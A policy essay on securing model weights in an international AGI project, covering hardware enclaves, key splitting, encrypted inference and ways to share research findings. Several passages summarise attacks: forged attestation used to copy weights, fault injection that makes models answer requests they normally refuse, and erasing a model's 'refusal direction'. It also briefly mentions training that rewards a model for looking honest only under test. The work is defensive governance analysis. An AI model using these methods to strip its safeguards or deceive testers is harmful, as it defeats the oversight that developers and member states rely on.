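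They also didn't measure traffic between servers, and the largest models may need more than one server. The eight GPUs have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory in total, which would fit a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter but not at two.

### What the member gains and what the custodian keeps

With a sealed copy, the trade ministry from the earlier example could test its negotiating position without showing it to the custodian or the host state. The model would keep working if an undersea cable failed. Answers would also arrive slightly sooner. Saving 80 milliseconds per query makes no difference to someone reading a reply, but an AI agent making 1,000 queries in a row would finish 80 seconds earlier.

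The member could not inspect the model's internals or remove its safeguards. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) suggests putting access controls, safety filters and logging inside the enclave, so every query must pass through them without anyone reading users' conversations.

The custodian would keep the key, control over updates and the power to set an expiry date. The member's independence depends largely on that date. The sealed software might run only with a permit signed by the custodian. If the permit lasts one day, the custodian can cut the member off almost as fast as it could close an API account. If it lasts 90 days and the custodian renews it weekly, the member always has at least 83 days left, which is much longer than the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models lasted.

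A long permit lets a dangerous model keep running after the custodian wants to withdraw it. The permit must also survive a restart, or a power cut during a dispute would leave the member with an encrypted file it has no key to open.

### Physical attacks on protected servers

Besides its GPUs, an AI server needs an ordinary processor, usually made by Intel or AMD, which runs its own enclave. In 2025 researchers published Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks on these enclaves. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

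Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap. KU Leuven put the cost of the Battering RAM device at under €50, while Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the two attacks. Both worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the WireTap attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They report that their equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, while earlier work had put the cost of equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They extracted attestation signing keys from fully updated Intel machines. With those keys, they could run AI workloads without protection and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check.

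This is the most worrying result for a joint project, because the custodian relies on attestation to decide whether to release the decryption key. A member with a stolen signing key could obtain the decryption key and copy the weights by presenting an open machine as a sealed one just once.

In September 2026 a fourth attack, DDRop, also forged attestation on current Intel servers. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built the board used in the attack from $159 of parts. The attacker has to control the server's software and visit the machine once, briefly, to install the board. The researchers say that people who might get that access include rogue technicians, suppliers, and officials who compel a data centre to let them in.

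| Attack | Products affected | Access needed | Cost | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Brief access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Access to the server's memory slots | Up to $1,000 | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5; NVIDIA's attestation indirectly | Access to the memory slots and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope; NVIDIA acknowledged the report |
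| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and Scalable SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | One brief visit and control of the server's software | $159 in parts | Intel and AMD coordinated the disclosure with the researchers |

"Out of scope" means that the maker never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position on the two earlier attacks, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the company plans no countermeasures to the KU Leuven team's attack. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports only that NVIDIA acknowledged TEE.fail and was preparing a statement.

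The makers' position is defensible for a cloud service, where the customer trusts the provider to physically secure the building. It is much less helpful when the seal is meant to keep out the building's owner.

A software update won't solve the problem, because Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger memory protection but could cover only 512 megabytes. The server version gave up some of that protection to cover a terabyte. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic as of 2026.

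### Attacks on AI chips

Research in 2026 also demonstrated attacks on NVIDIA's own chips, though mostly not the ones that would run a frontier model. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) covers an attack that gained full control of the host computer through a workstation card. This family of attacks works through software alone, so the attacker needs no special equipment.

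In November, a hobbyist with physical access to a restricted cryptocurrency-mining card defeated factory locks on its chip, which NVIDIA also uses in the A100, a data-centre GPU from 2020. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) reports that the card's usable memory rose from 8 to 80 gigabytes and that it ran about 1.2 times as fast as a retail A100. The attack unlocked features but stole no secrets, and the A100 predates NVIDIA's confidential computing. Still, the attack shows that a setting fixed in the factory may not stay fixed once someone else owns the chip.

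Third, in *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to make small language models on NVIDIA's Jetson boards, which are computers for robots, answer requests they would normally refuse. The attack required physical access but no login, and encrypted memory didn't stop it. Most of the work used laboratory equipment, though a kit costing under $1,000 also caused faults on one board. NVIDIA acknowledged the report.

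Horvath and colleagues point out that a separate filter on the same hardware could fail in the same way. A member might therefore disable the filters inside a sealed copy without reading the weights. This attack would be harder on a secret model than on the open models in the experiments, because the attacker could not practise on a private copy. Nobody has demonstrated it on a data-centre GPU.

### The curious operator and the state that owns the building

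These attacks mostly support the view that today's seals work better against a curious operator than against a state. An administrator trying to look at the weights, or a foreign hacker who has taken over the operating system, finds encrypted memory and usually gets no further. Someone who can open the server can defeat the protection for less than the price of a good phone. A rogue technician might manage this once, at some risk, but the government that owns the building can do it in private, on as many machines as it likes, and can order the staff to help.

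Operators can sometimes break the seal without opening the case. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. The custodian could refuse to release keys to that generation of chips, but it would have been exposed until somebody published the flaw.

How much a member government stands to lose by cheating its partners depends on whether they would find out. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes one of the DDRop demonstrations, in which researchers copied the memory of a protected machine and then restored its original state, leaving the victim with no sign of tampering. Without someone to inspect the hardware, the custodian would probably learn of a theft only if the thief used the weights carelessly.

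RAND's 2024 report on security levels strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that confidential computing requires the enclave to withstand physical attack, and Intel and AMD say their enclaves are not designed for this. So a sealed copy protected only by today's chips would not reach SL4 in a building that the custodian doesn't control.

The seal would still be worth having, because most people who want the weights are outside the building, and lowering the risk at every site would greatly reduce the project's total risk.

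Another gap in attestation is that it identifies the software and the chip but not their location. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can divert a connection from a genuine machine to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack.

Some services now check that a chip is in a secure data centre, or accept only chips on an approved list. *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for particular machines. A custodian could likewise release keys only to servers that it had bought and installed itself. This would keep the keys from a rogue machine elsewhere, but would give less protection to keys on the custodian's own servers, because all these measures depend on the building's operator being trustworthy.

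Members also have to trust the chip manufacturers. An attestation is only as trustworthy as the signing keys of Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, all American companies, and members outside the United States can do little to check how the chips work inside. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with using enclaves to enforce international agreements.

### Guards, sealed cabinets and inspectors

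If the chips can't keep the building's owner out, the custodian's staff might be able to. The custodian could lease a hall in the member's data centre, install the machines itself and control who enters, much as URENCO's centrifuge maker took over the assembly hall at Tricastin. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the related suggestion of keeping the weights in a few places whose security another party can verify, but warns that achieving security against the most capable states could take many years.

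Each part of such a guarded enclave would slow the work in a different way:

| Measure | What it adds | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Custodian's staff do all repairs | No member technician has a reason to open a server | Broken machines wait for a cleared person |
| Guards at all hours | Time to cut the power, which clears the readable weights from memory | Little day to day, but vetting and training delay the opening |
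| Tamper-evident cabinets | Evidence that somebody opened a server | Every repair ends with a new seal and a new attestation |
| Inspection visits | A check of seals and hardware against the custodian's records | Short stoppages, and no new permit if the member refuses a visit |

Repair delays depend mainly on where the staff live. At a site with 125 eight-GPU servers where two fail every week, the custodian's technicians would find eight servers out of use, about 6% of the total, if they visited every four weeks. The average loss would be about 3%, similar to the capacity lost to encryption. A resident team would nearly eliminate this loss, but a small member might need more guards and technicians than its few servers could justify.

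New software would cause longer delays, because each update needs more testing the more tightly the custodian controls what runs in the enclave. A member that depended on its sealed copy for cyber defence could be left waiting for a model that its attackers already had.

Foreign guards can't hold a building against the host country's army, but they can raise the alarm, erase the keys and cut the power, so that soldiers who break in find only an encrypted file. A state that planned ahead would do better to tamper with the servers on their way to the site, so the custodian would have to control deliveries and installation as well as entry to the building.

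The chips and the guards work best together. Guards make it harder to install an interposer, and encryption makes it harder for a bribed guard or technician to copy the weights. Encryption also keeps the custodian's foreign staff from reading the member's queries, which include some of its most sensitive data. Some governments would probably still refuse to have foreign staff on site.

### Closed models in other people's buildings

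Developers have already placed closed models in buildings they don't own. In January 2025, OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). OpenAI said it would work with Microsoft on the deployment. In late August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network for researchers at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories.

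The laboratory controls the machine, and a contractor, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the US government. The announcements don't mention any seal that would stop the machine's administrators from reading the weights. OpenAI may have relied on contracts, security clearances and the law, which all work better within one country than among nine. The placement took seven months from agreement to announcement, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-5.

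Microsoft had done something similar in May 2024, when it put OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud (one not connected to the internet) for American intelligence agencies. Microsoft built and ran that cloud, so the weights stayed with OpenAI's main business partner. Neither case tested whether a developer can keep its weights from a foreign government.

American cloud companies also serve closed models from data centres in Europe and Asia, so the weights, in some form, are already on foreign soil. But the cloud companies control those machines. The local government is a customer or a regulator, though it could raid the building.

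Google has come closer to a sealed copy. In August 2025 it made its Gemini models generally available on servers at customers' own sites, including air-gapped servers. The servers use NVIDIA's Blackwell chips and confidential computing. Google named Singaporean government agencies among its customers. Depending on the contract, Google, a partner or the customer can operate the machines. When a foreign government operates them in its own building, Google takes much the same risk as a custodian would in giving a member a sealed copy. But Google can choose its customers and which models to offer them, while a joint project would owe sealed copies of its best model to every member that had paid for it.

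## Splitting control so that no member can unlock the weights alone

A sealed copy keeps the weights from the member that hosts it, but the custodian has the key, which its host state could seize. Under split custody, nobody has the whole key, so several members have to agree before anyone can unlock the weights.

### MacAskill's nine keyholders

The nine founders in MacAskill's plan are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which the chip industry depends on. Forethought describes three arrangements for controlling the model:

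- Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them takes two-thirds of the founders, "if technically feasible".
- Half of the project's computing power is in the United States and the other half is in other founding states.
- The data centres have shut-off switches that the leaders of every founding state can use.

The lock and the switches are there in case the United States takes full control of the data centres once the project has built AGI.

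Two-thirds of nine is six, so any six founders could unlock the weights and any four could prevent this by refusing. The four chip-industry countries could block an unlock together, while the five intelligence partners would need one more founder to unlock the weights. The other eight founders could unlock them without the United States, although the United States has 52% of the votes and those eight have 15% combined.

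The voting rule gives the United States a veto that the lock doesn't enforce. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights, need two-thirds of the votes as well as two-thirds of the founders, and the other members together hold less than two-thirds of the votes.

The draft treaty attached to the plan leaves out the founders' separate consent and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. It also lets companies buy up to 23% of the shares, without voting rights. If companies bought all of these and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of every 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could pass major decisions alone. The other founders' main protection would then be the lock and the switches.

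A project could enforce the American veto by dividing the key into 12 parts, giving four to the United States and one to each other founder, and requiring nine to unlock the weights. The United States and any five others could then unlock them, but the other eight together could not. Those eight would therefore no longer be able to recover the model if the United States cut them off.

### How secret sharing works

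Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a version of the plan with footnotes, suggests Shamir's secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. Someone picks a random slope, here 3, and calculates points on the line 7 + 3*x* modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11:

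- At *x* = 1 the value is 10, so one member gets (1, 10).
- At *x* = 2 it is 13, which leaves 2, so another gets (2, 2).
- At *x* = 3 it is 16, which leaves 5, so the last gets (3, 5).

Two points determine a line. From *x* = 1 to *x* = 2 the value changes by 2 − 10 = −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back to *x* = 0 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. A member with only (1, 10) knows that the secret and the slope add to 10 modulo 11. Each of the 11 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was random, so one share reveals nothing about the secret.

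For a rule of six out of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients. Six points determine the curve, but to someone with only five, every possible secret is equally likely.

In practice, the project would split the encryption key rather than the weights. Each share is about as large as the secret, so splitting a two-terabyte file nine ways would produce 18 terabytes of shares. A strong encryption key is only 32 bytes, so the project could encrypt the weights once, give every member the encrypted file, and split the key into nine shares.

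Members can also create the key jointly so that nobody ever sees all of it. But the machines that trained the model had the weights in readable form for months beforehand, and cryptography cannot prove that nobody kept a copy.

### The lock works only while the model is off

The main difficulty is that a model has to be unlocked to run. Once six founders have unlocked the weights, a readable copy is in the memory of the machines that serve the model. Whoever controls those machines can try to copy it without further approval. A model in daily use runs around the clock, so the lock rarely protects it. In the takeover that MacAskill worries about, the model would probably already be running in American data centres.

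Asking for six approvals every time a machine starts wouldn't be practical. In the previous section's example, a site with 125 servers and two failures a week would have 104 restarts a year. Nine such sites would have 936, or more than two a day. The founders would probably automate their approval or leave the key on site, either of which would weaken the lock. Protected chips could combine the key shares where the operator can't read them, but the lock would then be only as strong as those chips.

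Split custody is much better suited to weights that nobody is using, such as a backup, a retired model or a new model awaiting a release decision. Members need additional controls for a running model.

### Computing on encrypted or divided data

In theory, members could use either of two techniques to run the model without ever assembling readable weights. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. Secure multi-party computation divides each number into random-looking shares on different servers, which exchange messages to produce the answer. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) suggests that several parties could govern a model jointly in this way, much as a safe-deposit box can require several keys. It notes that homomorphic encryption needs more computation, while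 secure multi-party computation needs more communication.

Homomorphic encryption is still very slow. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, took 94.5 seconds to read an encrypted 128-token prompt on one NVIDIA H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a trillion-parameter model would need about 53 minutes on the same eight chips before it began to answer. This method hides only the prompt, because the server uses the weights in readable form. Encrypting the weights as well would take more computation.

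Encrypted inference is quickly getting faster. A system by You and colleagues ran BERT-Base, a small language model, in 24.6 seconds on one A100 chip, compared with 602 seconds reported for an earlier system. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran all 32 layers of the Llama model on a single H100 with an encrypted prompt. A frontier service would still need encrypted inference to be thousands of times faster.

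Dividing the data is faster, and it can hide the weights too. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) ran 64 tokens through LLaMA-3.1-8B in 10.6 seconds, with one chip for each of two parties. It treats the weights as public by default but also works with weights that the parties hold in shares. Each run needs 160 gigabytes of new random key material. At the earlier example's rate of a million queries a day for 100,000 officials, that would be 160 petabytes a day, even if each query needed only one such run.

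Distance makes this worse, because the servers have to exchange many messages. For BERT-base, Ma and colleagues project that a connection with a round trip of four milliseconds would raise the time from 1.1 to 9.9 seconds. A round trip between Washington and Tokyo takes more than 100 milliseconds. Adding members also increases the delay. In tests on two tiny neural networks, *Federated Inference* (2026) found that going from two parties to four more than doubled the delay for one and nearly quadrupled it for the other, not counting the time messages spend in transit.

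The security of Ma and colleagues' method also depends on both servers following the procedure and not pooling their shares. If they pooled their shares, they could read everything. The custodian can't search queries for misuse if nobody can read them, although it could still check answers at the point where the user receives them.

*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of ways to secure hosted models, says that most tests of cryptographic methods stop at models the size of BERT. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, three parties took about five minutes per token. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) contrasts that with an overhead of less than 7% for protected hardware. Cryptography would give members much stronger control over a running model, but a joint project couldn't yet use it for a frontier service.

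### Placing different layers in different countries

A cheaper option is to give each country some of the model's layers, so that no country would need to hold the complete model. Each country would run a query through its own layers in turn and send the intermediate result to the next.

Researchers have now trained a moderately large model this way. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a 40-day training run over the internet that ended in June. The model had 8.6 billion parameters and was divided into seven stages, with each machine holding only one stage. In total, 330 outside machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, joined and left during the run. The run was 63% as efficient as training on a central cluster of H100 chips, and the resulting model was nearly as good.

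No outside contributor held the whole model, but the organiser, Pluralis Research, had all the parts. It alone ran the first and last stages, kept four machines in each of the others and saved regular copies of the model's state. A joint project that copied this arrangement would give one custodian the full weights. To avoid that, different governments would have to run different stages and keep the backups separate.

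Most distributed training doesn't try to keep the parts of the model separate. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, but every participant ran a full copy. Project Tapestry's federated method also gives each site the whole model.

It is unclear whether layer-splitting would work at the frontier. Avraham and colleagues argue that the network should be less of a bottleneck for larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data sent between stages but quadruples the computation within them. But their training run used about 3 × 10^22 operations, while MacAskill's draft treaty regulates runs above 10^27, more than 30,000 times as many.

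Such a model would be slow if its layers were far apart. If nine countries each held one group of layers and each hop took 100 milliseconds, every token would take 0.9 seconds and an answer of 400 tokens would take six minutes. The system could serve many users at once, but each would still have to wait. Putting the layers in neighbouring countries would shorten the wait but leave out the other countries.

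Splitting layers is also a poor substitute for secret sharing. If each of nine founders held a different ninth of the model, any one of them could stop it from running by refusing to take part. To reproduce the six-of-nine rule exactly, the project would have to cut the model into 126 pieces and store each piece in a different set of four countries. Any six founders would then have every piece between them, while any five would lack exactly one. Those five could probably train a replacement for the missing piece at a small fraction of the original cost, whereas under secret sharing five shares are worthless without a sixth.

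Participants could also collect the pieces over time by leaving and rejoining at different stages. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that keeps changing the stages so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together. For example, suppose one stage multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, so together they multiply by 30. Doubling the first number and halving the second gives 12 and 2.5, which still make 30. But someone who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 gets 15. The real method uses random matrices instead of single numbers.

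In simulations with models of up to about a billion parameters, changing the stages every 30 seconds made the model about 3% slower. Repairing a model made of mismatched pieces took at least 60% of the computing needed to train it from scratch. That is a large obstacle, but *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) sets a higher standard, which is that extracting a model must cost more than training it again.

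This defence assumes that an attacker controls only a small part of the network, which may hold for hundreds of volunteers but not for nine governments. Several founders could agree to copy their layers at the same moment, and those pieces would fit together. Long and colleagues also acknowledge that if nobody can extract a model, nobody can properly inspect or disable it, so a joint project would have to let its safety testers see all the stages.

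### Shut-off switches

Unlike the lock, shut-off switches work while the model is running. Their effectiveness depends heavily on their design, which Forethought does not give. If the switch sends a stop signal to a data centre, the host state can disconnect the switch before seizing the building. It would be safer if the chips ran only on expiring permits that the members had to renew, like those for sealed copies. The host would then have to defeat the chips' own protection to keep them running.

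A switch can't recover weights that a host has already copied. A single server may be enough to run the model, so the host could use machines outside the project. But without the project's data centres, it could run far fewer copies of the model at once, which matters if the danger is a country with millions of AI workers.

If any one founder can use its switch alone, each of the nine governments can also stop everyone's service. If each had an independent 5% chance of misusing its switch in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would again be 37%. Requiring two founders would cut the chance of misuse to about 7%, even if they didn't have to act at the same time. But the other founders would then need at least two governments among them willing to confront the United States.

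Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept such switches. In an alternative credited to Lukas Finnveden, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy those chips if others broke the agreement. The United States would find this easier to accept, since no foreign leader could stop American chips. But it would be a much weaker safeguard, because a government that had taken over the model could keep running it on its own chips.

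### A backup copy for members that lose access

Split custody would be more useful as insurance. The project could place an encrypted backup outside the host state and let members open it if the host cut them off. Businesses that depend on another company's software use a similar arrangement called escrow, in which an agent keeps the source code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt.

MacAskill's rule already allows this if the encrypted weights are also stored outside the United States. Any six of the other eight founders could decrypt them and run the model on the half of the project's chips that are on their territory. The backup would have to include the software that runs the model, and someone would have to update it with every release. If the host controlled the updates, it could make the backup useless by letting it go out of date.

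If a cut-off lets members open the backup and read the weights, a member that wants its own copy has a reason to provoke a cut-off, for example by breaking the rules until the host suspends its account. The treaty could exclude suspensions for misconduct, but the host might then claim that every suspension was for misconduct. Members would need a judge outside the host state who could settle such disputes within days.

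The backup would also change the host's incentives. Fear of releasing the weights should deter the host from cutting off members in a trade dispute, which is the backup's purpose. But the same fear might make it hesitate to suspend a model that turned out to be dangerous. And a host determined to cut off its partners would have a reason to sabotage the backup first.

A waiting period would reduce some of these problems. The June 2026 suspension lasted less than three weeks, so a backup with a 30-day wait would have stayed closed. Members facing a cyberattack might not be able to wait that long, but they could use an older model in the meantime.

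Giving the weights to eight governments would create eight new sites to defend, and no later settlement could reverse the transfer. The best use of split custody would be a backup that opens only on the machines of a second custodian in another member state, which would then run the service for everyone who had lost access. This would add only one site, and it would remove most of the reward for provoking a cut-off, since no member would get a copy of its own.

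### How many members should have to agree

A higher threshold makes the weights harder to steal but easier to lose. In the table, each share has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable when the founders need it, because its holder has lost it or refuses to use it. Separately, a thief has a 10% chance of obtaining each share. Both figures are illustrative.

| Founders needed | Founders that can block | Chance that too few shares are available | Chance that a thief obtains enough |
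|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 0.1% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 0.8% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 7 of 9 | 3 | 5% | 1 in 330,000 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 61% | 1 in 1 billion |

MacAskill's choice of six looks reasonable on these figures, but the shares would not be independent. If every founder stored its share in the same type of device, one flaw could expose them all. Allies also often refuse a request together.

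Even experts can lose key shares. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to rerun an election because decrypting the votes required shares from all three trustees, and one had lost theirs. If any six of nine shares can unlock the weights, the founders could lose three and still have access, but losing a fourth would lock the weights permanently. Founders should test their shares regularly and replace missing ones early. Six of them can issue a new set without assembling the key. They must also destroy the old shares, because any six of them would still unlock the weights, and a member that has left may have kept one.

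Coercion could target a single official or a whole government. A founder could protect its officials by splitting its own share again, for example between its government, parliament and highest court. That would do little against economic or military pressure on the country. The United States would need the shares of five of the other eight founders to open the weights, and several of those eight rely on it for their defence.

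A founder under pressure might hand over a false share. In the example with the secret 7, changing (2, 2) to (2, 3) would produce 6, and the members couldn't tell from the result who had cheated. A joint project would need one of the extended versions of secret sharing that let members check each share before combining them.

Deadlock is more likely than theft. Four founders could refuse to unlock a new model until they got their way on an unrelated issue, such as tariffs. The project could limit this risk by applying the six-founder rule only to a few decisions, such as releasing the weights or moving them to another custodian. It could also let the custodian install security fixes on its own authority.

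In an emergency, a pause should need fewer founders than opening the weights, because a pause is easy to reverse and opening the weights can't be undone. A short suspension like the one suggested earlier for the host could need only two founders, with four to extend it. Opening the weights should still take six, even if that means waking officials from Wellington to Berlin. Each founder would need someone on duty at all hours with the authority to use its share, or the decision could take days.

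## Sorting research findings by how dangerous they are to share

Split keys and sealed copies protect a file, but not what the project's researchers know. An engineer who learns that a certain training method needs half the usual computing power can explain the method in a few minutes, and the listener can then build a similar model without stealing any weights. A joint project therefore needs separate rules for its findings, and those rules have to allow for the fact that nobody can take back an explanation.

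### What a leaked method is worth

Models improve because developers use more chips and because they find better methods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT, estimates that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a year of better methods cuts the computing needed by a factor of about 2.8. This would reduce the cost of a $2.8 billion training run, the Oxford Blueprint's projection for 2027, to about $1 billion if computing were the only expense.

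The same researchers attributed only 5% to 40% of the gains in performance to better methods and the rest to larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many well-known improvements save little computing power on small models. Most of the savings they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and those savings grow with the size of the run. So a leaked method may be far more useful to a state with a huge cluster than to one with a few thousand chips. Both estimates stop at 2023, before developers began training models at length to reason, and the current pace of progress could be quite different.

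### Four questions for a new finding

A project could sort each finding by asking:

- How much ability does it add? For a training method, the answer might be the share of computing it saves. For other findings, it might be a dangerous skill that the model didn't have before.
- How soon would others find it? If a rival is three months from the same result, secrecy gains the project three months at most. Two teams reaching a result independently is a sign that others are close.
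- Do partners need it to check safety? A member can't judge a safety test that it isn't allowed to see.
- Can someone use it without its authors? Some findings fit in one sentence. Others depend on months of practice, as Pakistan discovered with its stolen centrifuge designs.

The table applies these questions to five typical findings. The ratings are rough, and a particular finding could differ from its type.

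| Finding | Ability it adds | Time until others find it | Needed to check safety | Usable without its authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method | Usually little | Months | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability tool | Little at first | Months to years | Yes | Yes, with access to a model's internals |
| Training shortcut | A lot | Often months | Rarely | Yes, with enough chips |
| Data recipe | A lot | Perhaps years | In part | Partly, since the user also needs the data |
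| Security flaw | A way in, but no new skill for the model | Unpredictable | Yes, by whoever has to fix it | Yes, at once |

An evaluation method should normally go to every member. The project might hold back test questions about weapons, and it shouldn't publish the other questions, because developers could train their models on the answers. Members' safety testers should also get interpretability tools, which are programs for studying a model's internal computations. These tools are of little use to someone without access to a model's weights, but findings about the project's own model are more sensitive.

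A training shortcut is the clearest case for restriction, because only the teams that train models need it and anyone with enough chips could copy it. A data recipe, which lists the sources, filters and proportions of the training data, deserves similar protection. But auditors may need part of it to check, for example, whether the developers removed papers on making viruses more infectious, or whether test questions got into the training data. The custodian can show them the evidence on those points without handing over the whole recipe.

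Security flaws are hard to disclose because the members who need the warning may also be able to exploit them. Suppose a researcher finds a way to read the weights inside a sealed copy. Every member that hosts a copy is at risk of theft, but could also use the flaw to open its own. The custodian should send out a repair first and explain it afterwards. If the flaw is in the chips and no repair exists, the custodian may have to stop renewing permits for the affected machines, and should give the members a reason.

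### What even rivals could share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines a harder version of this problem, in which the partners are rivals such as the United States and China. It considers four risks: joint work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden backdoor in shared software.

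They judge that research on verification and on shared protocols is easier to do together than work on infrastructure and evaluations:

| Area | Why sharing is easier or harder | Remaining problem or safer part |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Easier: it mostly confirms claims about a system and rarely improves the system | Inspectors may learn about a data centre's hardware and security |
| Protocols and best practices | Easier: they write down what all sides already know, and nobody needs access to a model | States may push standards that favour their own companies |
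| Infrastructure | Harder: computers and software built for safety work can also train dangerous models | General testing software, such as Britain's Inspect, reveals little |
| Evaluations | Harder: the methods can show how to get more out of a model, or give a builder of dangerous systems a target | Tests for false or biased answers need few secrets |

To deal with backdoors in verification tools, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. They also cite an encouraging precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both sides benefited from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

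These are expert judgements, not measurements, and the paper doesn't advise against cooperation in the harder areas. The judgements do suggest a minimum for what members of a joint project should share. If rivals could work together on verification and protocols, members that share a treaty and a budget have little reason to keep such work from each other. Rivals can avoid sensitive evaluations, but members of a joint project would own a model that might help with biological weapons, so they would have to test it for that.

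### Findings that improve safety and ability together

Many findings concern both safety and ability. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer, is a standard way of making models follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It also made them much more useful, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a safety technique that improves performance. Another of their examples is the instruction to "think step by step", which helps testers find out what a model can do and also raises its scores on many tasks. Trying to restrict a finding that short would be hopeless once a few hundred people knew it.

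Interpretability findings can be just as hard to classify. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models and found that refusal depended largely on a single direction, or pattern of numbers, in each model's internal values. Erasing that pattern made the models answer harmful requests. Safety teams can use this finding to understand how fragile refusals are, but someone who steals a model could use it to work out which part to disable.

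A project can often deal with such cases by splitting the finding. Every member needs to know, before it agrees to host a copy, that a simple change to the weights removes the refusals, but only a few testers need to know where the pattern is in the project's own model. Similarly, a member could learn that a new training method made the model more honest, see the test results, and send a tester to repeat the tests, without receiving the training code.

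Splitting doesn't always work, because a tester who can't see how a model was trained may miss that the training rewarded it for looking honest during tests. I expect secrecy to do more harm than good in such a case, so the project should let a few testers from other members see the method, under the same secrecy rules as the people who developed it.

### Intelsat's open files and the atomic partners' closed ones

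Two earlier partnerships led by the United States handled technical knowledge in opposite ways. Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill modelled his plan, gave its members free access to all its inventions, technical data and information, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that their technology was too far behind. Access to American technology was one of their main reasons for joining.

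The openness seems to have helped. Intelsat covered the whole world by 1969, five years after its founding, and kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, so its members duplicated little of its work in that time. But sharing information did not make them independent. The United States agreed to launch Symphonie, a Franco-German satellite of the 1970s, only if its owners didn't use it commercially. That helped persuade Europe to build its own rocket, Ariane. Forethought notes that the rockets that launched satellites could also carry nuclear weapons. The partners shared satellite technology freely, but the more dangerous rocket technology stayed under national control.

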